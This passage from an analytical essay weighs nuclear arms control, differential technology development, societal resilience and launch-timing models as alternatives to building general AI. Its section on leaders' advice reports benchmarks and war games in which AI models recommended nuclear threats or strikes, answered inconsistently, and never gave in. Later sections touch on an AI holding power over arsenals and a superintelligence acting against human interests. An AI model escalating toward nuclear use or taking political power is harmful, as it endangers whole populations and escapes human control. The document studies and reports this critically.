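A simpler remedy for false alarms is to give people longer to notice them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a mistake. A better warning system might prevent such errors, but governments could also make their missiles slower to launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. If governments took these warheads off their missiles, and engineers needed several hours to put them back, nobody could launch them because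 of an error that lasted twenty minutes. But in a crisis both sides might race to put them back, and each might mistake the other's haste for preparation to attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea would have less need to hurry, because it could still retaliate while its land missiles were unready.

Storing warheads separately also makes an unauthorised launch much harder. China, India and Pakistan are thought to store nearly all of theirs this way, although China may now keep a few dozen on missiles. The United States took its bombers off alert and put their weapons into storage in 1992. A country can take such steps by itself, without a treaty or AI.

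### What arms control has achieved

Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is 83 per cent below the peak of about 70,300 in 1986, a figure given by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the main agreements between Washington and Moscow:

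| Agreement | What it did | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Capped the number of missile launchers | Satellites and other intelligence |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km; the two sides destroyed 2,692 | Inspections on site |
| START I (1991) | Limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchanges of data, satellites |
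| Presidential initiatives (1991) | Withdrew about 5,000 American and 13,000 Russian short-range warheads | No agreed checks |
| SORT (2002) | Limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads | None of its own; it relied on START I |
| New START (2010) | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, exchanges of data, satellites |

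Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and ask to see its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect their secrets, but the inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the number declared for that missile. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011. By 2012, the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces.

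The treaty left a lot out, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, and it did not limit warheads in storage. It also did not cover short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Both countries still kept more than enough warheads to destroy each other.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in nuclear arsenals since 1986 the treaties caused. Kristensen and colleagues object when officials credit recent agreements, because most of the cuts came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) reports critics' view that Russia would probably have reduced its forces without New START. If they are right, political change caused much of the fall. But that change did not need AI either, and the treaties at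 least let each side see that the other was cutting.

Smaller arsenals mainly make a nuclear war less destructive, so having 83 per cent fewer warheads doesn't make war 83 per cent less likely. Limiting the destruction still matters a great deal for existential risk, which depends on whether civilisation could recover afterwards.

### Arms control in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. American officials want a new treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

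In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that each country could nearly double its deployed arsenal by fully loading every missile and bomber, but it considers this highly unlikely. Adding warheads to submarines and land-based missiles would take many months or even years, though crews could load the bombers within days or weeks.

China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) says it is on pace for more than 1,000 by 2030, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. China would have to add roughly 80 or 90 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by 2030, and Kristensen and Korda think it added about 20 in 2025. The projections may therefore be too high, but China has built three new missile silo fields and, by the Pentagon's count, loaded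 more than 100 missiles into them.

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the same group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called this "useful but woefully insufficient". He noted that the three countries, Britain and France have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

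As a modest first step, Lewis proposes that the presidents of the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. By his figures the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492, so no country would have to scrap any, and they could be counted by satellite. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them. But it might delay the next round of building while the three countries talked.

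### The reply that the danger remains

A defender of AI can fairly say that this is a poor result for more than half a century of arms control. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running. Nuclear war is also a state risk, one that builds up over time, so partial success only slows the buildup.

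Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 0.4 per cent a year. Over fifty years that comes to about 18 per cent. If arms control and safer alert practices halved the yearly chance, the fifty-year chance would be under 10 per cent. Over five hundred years, however, even the lower rate comes to about 63 per cent, so the defender is right that measures like these will not make humanity permanently safe.

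An alternative such as arms control can make general AI unnecessary even if some danger of nuclear war remains, as long as that danger is too small to justify the risk from AI. Estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war are already low, and halving the chance of war over the next fifty years would give people that long to look for a permanent solution.

Macias also favours haste because he thinks one of the militarised societies left after a nuclear war would eventually build general AI as a weapon, and that it would be better for Western democracies to build it first. This makes preventing nuclear war more valuable, but it is a reason to support anything that prevents one, including treaties. The argument also assumes that democracies racing against China and Russia would not build general AI partly as a weapon themselves.

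### What AI could add to treaties

Russia has opposed intrusive inspections, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases any time soon. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes using satellites instead. Radar satellites can see airfields at night and through cloud. An AI program would count the bombers in the radar images, then direct a satellite with a sharper camera to read codes painted on the aircraft. Countries could also open their silo doors at agreed times to show which silos were empty.

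Cheating on a large scale would be difficult. Loading one type of large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass over more often should detect the cranes and lorries. But satellites cannot distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, and they would miss some smaller violations. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar uncertainty in the early 1980s, when they kept to SALT II, an unratified treaty without inspections.

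This plan uses narrow tool AI to recognise aircraft in photographs. It would also work, though less conveniently, if people counted the aircraft.

More advanced AI might solve a harder problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, as described in War on the Rocks, that arms control is so rare because a country may have to prove its compliance by showing its enemy things that would help the enemy attack it. An AI inspector could in principle examine a whole missile base, report only whether the country was complying, and erase everything else it had learned. Both governments would have to believe that it had erased the rest and that neither of them had tampered with it. They would probably find this easier to believe of a simple device that both could take apart than of a general AI that nobody fully understands.

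Better verification would also leave the main obstacle, political disputes, in place. Russia suspended New START in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Neither dispute was about how to count warheads. Even after inspections stopped, American intelligence concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, as Liang and Kimball report in *New START on the Brink* (2026). Talks on space weapons seem to have had the same problem. An Aerospace Corporation study (2024) found that verification was often blamed when politics had stalled the negotiations.

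### Would leaders get better advice?

AI might help leaders avoid escalation by reading far more intelligence reports than their staff can, or by finding a compromise that both sides could accept. Experiments so far give little reason to rely on it for this.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 invented situations to eight AI models, varying the country in charge and some of the wording. In the situations about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. GLM, the model with the highest figure, recommended a threat in 22 per cent of its answers and a strike in only about 1 per cent. These figures are hard to judge, because there was no correct answer and a threat might sometimes prevent a war. It is more worrying that when the researchers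 asked exactly the same question about escalation five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, and an accident occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. One model was passive in open-ended crises but was willing to launch a full-scale nuclear attack when it would otherwise lose at a deadline.

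These games had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory, and developers have since released more capable models. A future system might well give wiser advice. But a president could take its advice without letting it act by itself, so the prospect of wiser advice is mainly an argument for capable AI tools.

Leaders also have to want the advice. Hours before the Shenzhen summit, Trump said of nuclear weapons, "You only need about ten", and then said that making deep cuts would be hard for him. He already thought, without advice from a superintelligence, that his country had more warheads than it needed.

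### Would AI need to hold power?

If the obstacle is distrust or a lack of will, Macias has to explain how AI would remove it. An AI that checks compliance with treaties or suggests compromises leaves the decision to the same leaders. An extremely persuasive AI might change their minds, but if it could reliably get presidents to do what they had been determined not to do, it would hold much of their power in practice.

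Macias wants general AI to do more than advise. He suggests that people would let it replace human political systems, partly because it would have no national interest of its own. But an AI trained by an American company under American law, or controlled by the Chinese government, would presumably serve its owners' aims. Two such AIs could distrust each other for the same reasons their governments do now.

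A single AI that governed every nuclear power would avoid this problem, but those countries would first have to give it control of their arsenals. That would take far more trust than letting inspectors count covered warheads, and at present the countries cannot agree to stay below a limit that all three already meet.

Macias makes a similar objection to other people's plans. When a reader suggested designing better institutions, he asked how anyone would export them to Russia, China and North Korea against the wishes of their ruthless ruling elites. He argues that countries that followed AI's lead would gain a decisive advantage. The others might then have to copy them, much as Russia and China gave up central planning to keep pace with richer economies. This could work over several decades, but Russia, China and North Korea would have nuclear weapons throughout, and their leaders would see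 the change coming.

AI could also reduce the danger without requiring countries to trust each other, by making nuclear weapons useless. Macias mentions missile shields, and a superintelligence might design one that stopped nearly every warhead. But until the shield is finished, a country whose missiles will soon be useless has a reason to build many more of them, or to make threats while they still work. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002. The Federation of American Scientists now suggests that the United States might have to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, to get concessions from China.

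As a milder option, governments could ask an AI to settle narrow questions, such as whether a missile test had broken a treaty. The AI would need only a little authority, which governments could take back, but they would need to have a treaty first.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Faster weapons and faster analysis could leave leaders with less time to decide. If one side's AI can plan and order a conventional attack in minutes, the other side may feel that it must let its own AI respond, because a human committee would be too slow. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down so that tempers can cool. Petrov's decision also depended on a person having time to doubt a machine's warning.

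Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda note that AI is assumed, for now, to do mainly support work in nuclear command, such as maintenance and training. But Payne cites experiments by Michael Horowitz and a colleague which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. That could tempt a government to automate more than it should.

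AI might also expose weapons that countries rely on hiding. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on lorries, which patrol away from their bases so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. Under Morić and Korda's plan, each lorry would show its markings to satellites while on base but could hide them on patrol. Software that counts lorries on a base could help an enemy search for them in a forest. If AI could find submarines as well, a country might no longer be sure it could retaliate. It could respond by building more missiles, or by keeping them ready to fire at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

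It is uncertain whether AI could ever find enough hidden weapons for a surprise attack to succeed. But the fear that it could might be enough to raise the risk of war, because military planners tend to prepare for the worst when they don't know what an enemy can do. A treaty could limit how closely each side tracked the other's patrols, though compliance would be hard to check.

The advantage Macias expects from general AI is itself a danger. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that the United States was a year away from a superintelligence that could disarm them. They might sabotage American data centres or threaten war to stop the project, and American leaders might do the same if China were ahead. Either government could act on this fear even if the superintelligence would never have worked.

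The risk of building general AI includes the risk that building it causes a nuclear war. A government could reassure its rivals by sharing the technology or letting them inspect the project. But the rivals would have to trust the government before the AI was built, and the AI was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

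## Can society speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones?

Biodefence and arms control each reduce one kind of danger. A broader alternative to general AI is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, a government might pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses while restricting experiments that make viruses more contagious.

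The strategy tries to change the order in which technologies arrive. Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that vaccines didn't have to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that followed European ships to the Americas.

### From Bostrom to d/acc

Bostrom named the idea in 2002, in *Existential Risks*. He thought that stopping the development of a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that governments and funders could affect how soon it arrived and what arrived before it. In biology, he wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors developed as early as possible and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

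*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. It distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. The examples in the third column are Sandberg's, and the AI examples show how the categories might apply to AI.

| Kind | What it does | Familiar example | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Methods for giving AI systems safe goals |
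| Defensive | Leaves the technology alone but limits the harm | Seat belts | Better computer security |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | Tool AI instead of general AI |

Solar power is probably the best example of this strategy working. Early panels were far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and companies kept investing in them, at first because fossil fuels might run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg notes that the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, a panel that cost $100 would cost about $11 after ten doublings. Cheap panels also make people less interested in building coal plants, which slows the dangerous technology without a ban.

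But this took decades, and everyone knew which technology solar panels were meant to replace. Safety technology can also arrive too late to work well. The United States began requiring code locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and adopted them slowly, and some codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought a version of the strategy to a wider audience in November 2023 with his essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay was a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but thought AI called for unusual care. He named his alternative "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025),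 again argued for favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm.

The word "decentralised" adds to Bostrom's idea a concern about who gains power from a protective technology. A worldwide surveillance system might prevent attacks, but whoever ran it could become a tyrant. A good air filter protects a family without giving anyone power over them.

Even Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone against superintelligence. Bitcoinist reports that he also wants governments to be able to cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if an AI threat starts to get out of control.

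### Whether superintelligence should come first

Bostrom's principle does not clearly count against general AI, because he considered superintelligence one of the protective technologies. In *Existential Risks*, his 2003 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that superintelligence should arrive before inventions such as nanotechnology, because it could make them less dangerous, while they would do little to make it safe.

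*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* identifies the main problem with this argument, which is that hurrying to build superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe. People could instead slow the other technologies so that superintelligence still arrives first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence built today would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that ten years of research would halve that risk. Suppose also that within those ten years somebody will learn to design new organisms with a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, unless a superintelligence already exists to prevent it.

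| Plan | Risk from organisms | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence today | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Wait ten years | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Wait, with defences against the organisms | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Wait, and keep anyone from designing the organisms until afterwards | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Building superintelligence today is safer than simply waiting, but waiting is better if people use the time to build defences or can hold back the dangerous biology. So the same principle can favour building general AI early or late, depending on how fast safety research reduces the danger of AI, how much other danger arrives in the meantime, and how much of that danger people can prevent without AI.

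*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* roughly guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research might reduce this by one percentage point. On those figures, hurrying makes sense only if each year without superintelligence adds more than one percentage point of other existential risk. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters together add about 0.003 points a year, roughly 300 times too little. Only future technologies such as synthetic biology might add enough.

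The one-point figure is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If safety researchers made no progress, waiting for them would gain nothing. If they must study more advanced systems to learn much, stopping all development would be a poor use of the time.

Bostrom's claim that other technologies can't make superintelligence safer is also too strong. He made one exception himself, because nanotechnology might make it possible to copy a human brain into a computer, which could be a safer route to superintelligence than AI. The 2022 paper adds that genetically enhanced researchers might be better at making AI safe, although they would probably also build it faster.

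Superintelligence might not remove the later dangers either. Sandberg observes that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet still invent technologies they cannot handle well.

### AI tools that arrive sooner

The research organisation Forethought applies the strategy within AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that some uses of AI could help people get through it. It puts the most promising ones in three groups:

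- Tools for judgement, which might forecast the effects of a new technology, check facts, or help people think through moral questions.
- Tools for coordination, which might find a deal that rival companies or countries would all accept, or check that everybody was keeping to it.
- Tools against particular dangers, which might automate AI safety research, protect AI models from theft, or watch for new pathogens.

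Some of these would arrive anyway, because companies could sell them. Forethought thinks it may be possible to bring forward tools that the market neglects by months or even years, though it doesn't expect anyone to speed up a major application by decades. Suppose a charity wants an AI that warns officials when they are about to make a serious mistake. It could collect records of past mistakes to train the system on, and write tests to check whether a new version is better. It could also build software that helps an existing model work through a decision in steps, and persuade an AI company to give the project computing power. It could then make the tool easy to use and get a few government departments ready to try it.

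A few months could matter if they changed which technology came first. Suppose AI companies will build a dangerous system in 30 months, and an AI able to do useful safety research would ordinarily arrive in 32. If better training data brought the safety research AI forward by six months, it would arrive four months before the dangerous system instead of two months after. Researchers would then have some time to use it, though four months may still be too short to solve the problem.

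Forethought's main practical argument is that one organisation can speed up a tool alone, while delaying a dangerous technology may require everyone to agree. Sandberg makes the same point about research funding. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. If ten companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous product, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will keep it.

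This advantage makes protective tools a more practical alternative than a worldwide ban, but it applies more to inventing a tool than to using it. One charity can pay for software that checks compliance with a treaty, but both governments have to trust the software before it can be useful.

Slowing a technology is sometimes possible too. Sandberg's examples suggest that bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority makes the decisions. A 1995 treaty banned weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and it has largely held. In the 1990s, the American government also tried to stop advanced encryption from spreading, but failed because code is easy to copy. The most advanced AI is easier to control than encryption was, because training it requires enormous data centres, but many companies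 and governments want it badly.

### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

To speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones, people have to be able to tell them apart. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers.

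A technology's effects are easier to predict when it acts directly on a known problem. For example, a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption that protects bank accounts and state secrets. We can tell that quantum-resistant encryption would help without knowing when such a computer will arrive. Google and the US National Security Agency are among those trying to get this encryption into use before then. DNA screening is a similar case.

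Forethought's coordination tools are harder to classify as protective or dangerous. A system that helps governments make binding commitments could help them keep a treaty, but it could also make their threats more believable. Forethought warns that such tools might let a small group seize power, or lead humanity to commit itself permanently to a bad choice. These risks are greater because funders can act alone, so one overconfident funder is enough to speed up a tool that everyone else rightly considers dangerous.

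Sandberg thinks the strategy fits general-purpose technologies poorly because their effects are varied and hard to foresee. This is a bigger problem for Bostrom's use of the strategy than for its use as an alternative to general AI. If experts cannot reliably say whether a negotiation program would do more good than harm, they should be much less confident about a superintelligence.

### Do protective tools need frontier models?

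A defender of general AI could object that many of these tools depend on it. An AI that can do most safety research would probably also be good at making AI more powerful. If companies must build very advanced general systems before the best protective tools can exist, people cannot avoid the risk by choosing the tools instead.

The objection is right about some tools. Forethought expects broad AI progress to drive many of the applications it wants, and much of its advice is about having data and users ready when new models arrive. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) says that automating research in one field could help automate it in others, and so speed up AI generally. It says negotiation tools would probably have very little such effect.

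Other protective technologies, such as respirators and quantum-safe encryption, need no new AI model. People could also build a fact-checker or a better disease-monitoring system on existing models, which already pose risks whether or not anyone uses them for protection. Only tools that need a more dangerous generation of AI require taking on the risk they are meant to reduce. Even those tools might need a model that is more capable but not more autonomous.

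The remaining worry is that help with today's models won't last. According to the appendices, market forces may overtake a charity's investment, and a new generation of AI may make its software useless. Datasets should last longer than software written for one model. But if each new generation creates dangers that only tools based on that generation can handle, defenders will have to keep building new tools.

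### Preparing society instead of restricting AI

Some researchers would put most of the effort into making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, of which AI alignment is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and that it must become central. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe.

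In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on AI models depend on a single barrier. Other developers can match the leading models within months, and a breakthrough that made training cheaper could break the barrier completely. Resilience instead spreads protection across hospitals, laboratories, software companies and governments, and it works wherever an attack comes from.

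They also apply something close to the least restrictive alternative test. They think restricting AI companies needs a stronger justification when the harm hasn't happened yet and when a less restrictive measure, such as investing in resilience, could deal with the danger. If they are right about resilience, humanity also has less need for a superintelligence to protect it.

This argument is strongest for misuse, where the attackers are people with limited resources. It is weaker for a superintelligence that acts against human interests, because the superintelligence could look for whatever the defenders had missed. Resilience also depends on recovering and learning from attacks, which would be impossible if an attack caused human extinction.

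Resilience does not happen by itself either. Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments' struggle to pass laws, provide money and make agencies work together. Mengesha adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of resilience are spread widely while a few organisations bear the costs, so each of them has a reason to spend too little.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

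Computer security is the best place to see whether protective technology can keep up, because attackers and defenders already use the same AI. Both look for flaws in software, attackers to exploit them and defenders to repair them.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have already faced a similar technology. For years, programs called fuzzers have fed software huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, finding flaws on a scale that no person could. Anyone can download a fuzzer, including criminals, but fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can. Language models could also come to be used mainly for defence. For example, the AI system that searched Linux for flaws also drafted the repairs.

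But a repair protects only those who install it. Suppose a hospital program has 100 flaws, and attackers know about five of them. Attackers and the program's developers then both use a new AI to find the same 90 flaws, including those five, and the developers repair all 90. A hospital that installs the update no longer has any flaw that attackers know about. A hospital that doesn't install it now has 90 such flaws instead of five, so it is much easier to attack than before.

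Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this problem. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and consider programmes for defenders such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They also note that an attacker can use a new AI at once, while organisations are slow to adopt new technology. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered, but only after a lot of damage.

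Defenders are also creating new targets. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned that AI was becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people could safeguard it. If an electricity company used AI both to detect intruders and to run its network, an attacker who could mislead the AI might be able to cut off the power.

The evidence from 2026 therefore doesn't show that defence gains as much as attack everywhere. Well-funded software companies may gain more than their attackers, while a small hospital may be worse off. Much of what the hospital needs is ordinary, such as working backups and staff to install updates. A more powerful AI would help it only if somebody there had the time and money to use it.

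Bostrom wrote in 2002 that technology that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless responsible countries have it first. By that standard, general AI protects people only if defenders get it before attackers do and use it during their lead. In cybersecurity, that lead now lasts only months, which is less time than many hospitals take to replace a computer.

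## If general AI is needed, must it be built now?

Even if biodefence, arms control and AI tools cannot protect people well enough, and humanity will have to build general AI one day, it could wait twenty years and use the time to make the AI safer. Delay is an alternative like the others, and in one way it requires people to give up less, because they eventually get the same AI. But a war or a pandemic might come during the wait, and many people alive today would die of old age before the AI could help them.

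### How long to wait

A simple model compares these costs. Let *a* be the chance that general AI would destroy humanity if people launched it now, and suppose that safety research makes this chance fall at a rate *s* each year. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. A successful launch removes all the other dangers. If people launch after *t* years, then:

Chance of survival = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *a*)

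The first part is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. During one more year of waiting, research lowers the AI risk by about *sa*. Meanwhile the other dangers take away a share *h* of whatever chance of survival humanity has, which is *h*(1 − *a*). So people should keep waiting while *sa* is larger than *h*(1 − *a*), and launch when the two are equal:

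*a* / (1 − *a*) = *h* / *s*

As an invented example, suppose that the AI risk is 10 per cent today and falls at a rate *s* of 10 per cent a year, to about 9 per cent next year and 3.7 per cent in ten years. Suppose also that *h* is 0.1 per cent a year, roughly what Ord's estimates imply for all dangers except AI combined. Then *h*/*s* is 0.01, and people should wait about 23 years, until the AI risk is near 1 per cent.

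Now let *h* be the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, from any cause. Bostrom sets this at 2.5 per cent, because the average person has about 40 years left. Then *h*/*s* is 0.25, and people should launch as soon as the AI risk is below 20 per cent. The risk is already 10 per cent, so they should launch today.

| Launch | AI risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives (*h* = 0.1%) | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch (*h* = 2.5%) |
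|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| In 10 years | 3.7% | 95.4% | 75.0% |
| In 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% | 55.7% |
| In 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% | 28.6% |

The AI and the research are the same in both columns, so whether general AI must be built now depends on which deaths count. If the aim is to prevent extinction, launching today fails the necessity condition, because it adds nine percentage points of AI risk to avoid about two points of other risk. If the aim is to save as many of the people now alive as possible, even a ten-year delay is too long.

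The answer also depends on how fast safety research reduces the AI risk, especially when *h* is higher. With *h* at 0.1 per cent, some waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than 0.9 per cent a year. With *h* at 2.5 per cent, it would have to fall faster than 22 per cent a year.

But the figure of 2.5 per cent is too high for the next few years. Most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At 0.8 per cent, the rule gives a wait of about three years in the example, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. The rule doesn't support waiting for decades, because the death rate among those people would rise as they aged.

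### Earlier models

Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal model of this kind from 2021, which weighed the state risk that accumulates over time against the one-time transition risk of launching superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also counted only existential risk, but assumed that AI risk falls by a fixed number of percentage points each year instead of a fixed proportion. Under both models, a long delay can be the best choice. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in technology can be best if it makes extinction less likely.

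Some economists' models, however, offer reasons not to wait. In 2020 Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could raise humanity's long-run chance of survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk in the meantime. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. The planner accepts far more risk if the AI also makes people live longer.

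### Bostrom's calculations

That is the kind of benefit Bostrom's 2026 paper concentrates on. Its first model has no waiting in it at all. People either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everybody's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if

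(1 − *a*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any AI risk below about 97 per cent.

Nearly all of the 97 per cent threshold comes from the value of ending ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is therefore very little evidence about whether people need general AI to protect them from war or pandemics.

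His second model lets people wait while the AI risk falls. It turns out to be almost the same as the simple rule, with each person's chance of dying in place of the chance of extinction. If the AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19 per cent. Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time:

- People may care less about years further in the future. He reduces the value of each later year by 3 per cent, which makes a distant 1,400-year life less tempting and so favours waiting.
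- Life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer. He supposes that it is twice as good, which favours haste.
- Extra years may matter less to people who already have many. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. This favours waiting again.

| Model, if AI risk falls by 10% a year | AI risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
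| Life expectancy only | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less | Launch now | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 12.5 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. Suppose that launching AI today would carry a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody. In the life-expectancy model, the best wait is 9.4 years if that risk falls by 10 per cent a year. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls by just 1 per cent a year, the model favours launching at once, despite the 50 per cent risk, because waiting would gain people so little.

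Even in the version in the last row, the recommended policy involves very large risks. If the AI risk is 50 per cent today, the policy is to wait until it falls to about 21 per cent and then launch.

### Pausing once the AI exists

Safety research will probably advance unevenly. Before general AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it in closed conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

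In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. If the system starts with a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody, the best pause is 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent, and waiting longer would do existing people more harm than good. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means hurrying to general AI, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use.

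Like the simple rule, this advice depends on whose deaths count. If we put the same scenario into the simple rule and count only extinction, with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best pause is about 33 years. Humanity's chance of survival is then 92 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after a pause of 1.3 years.

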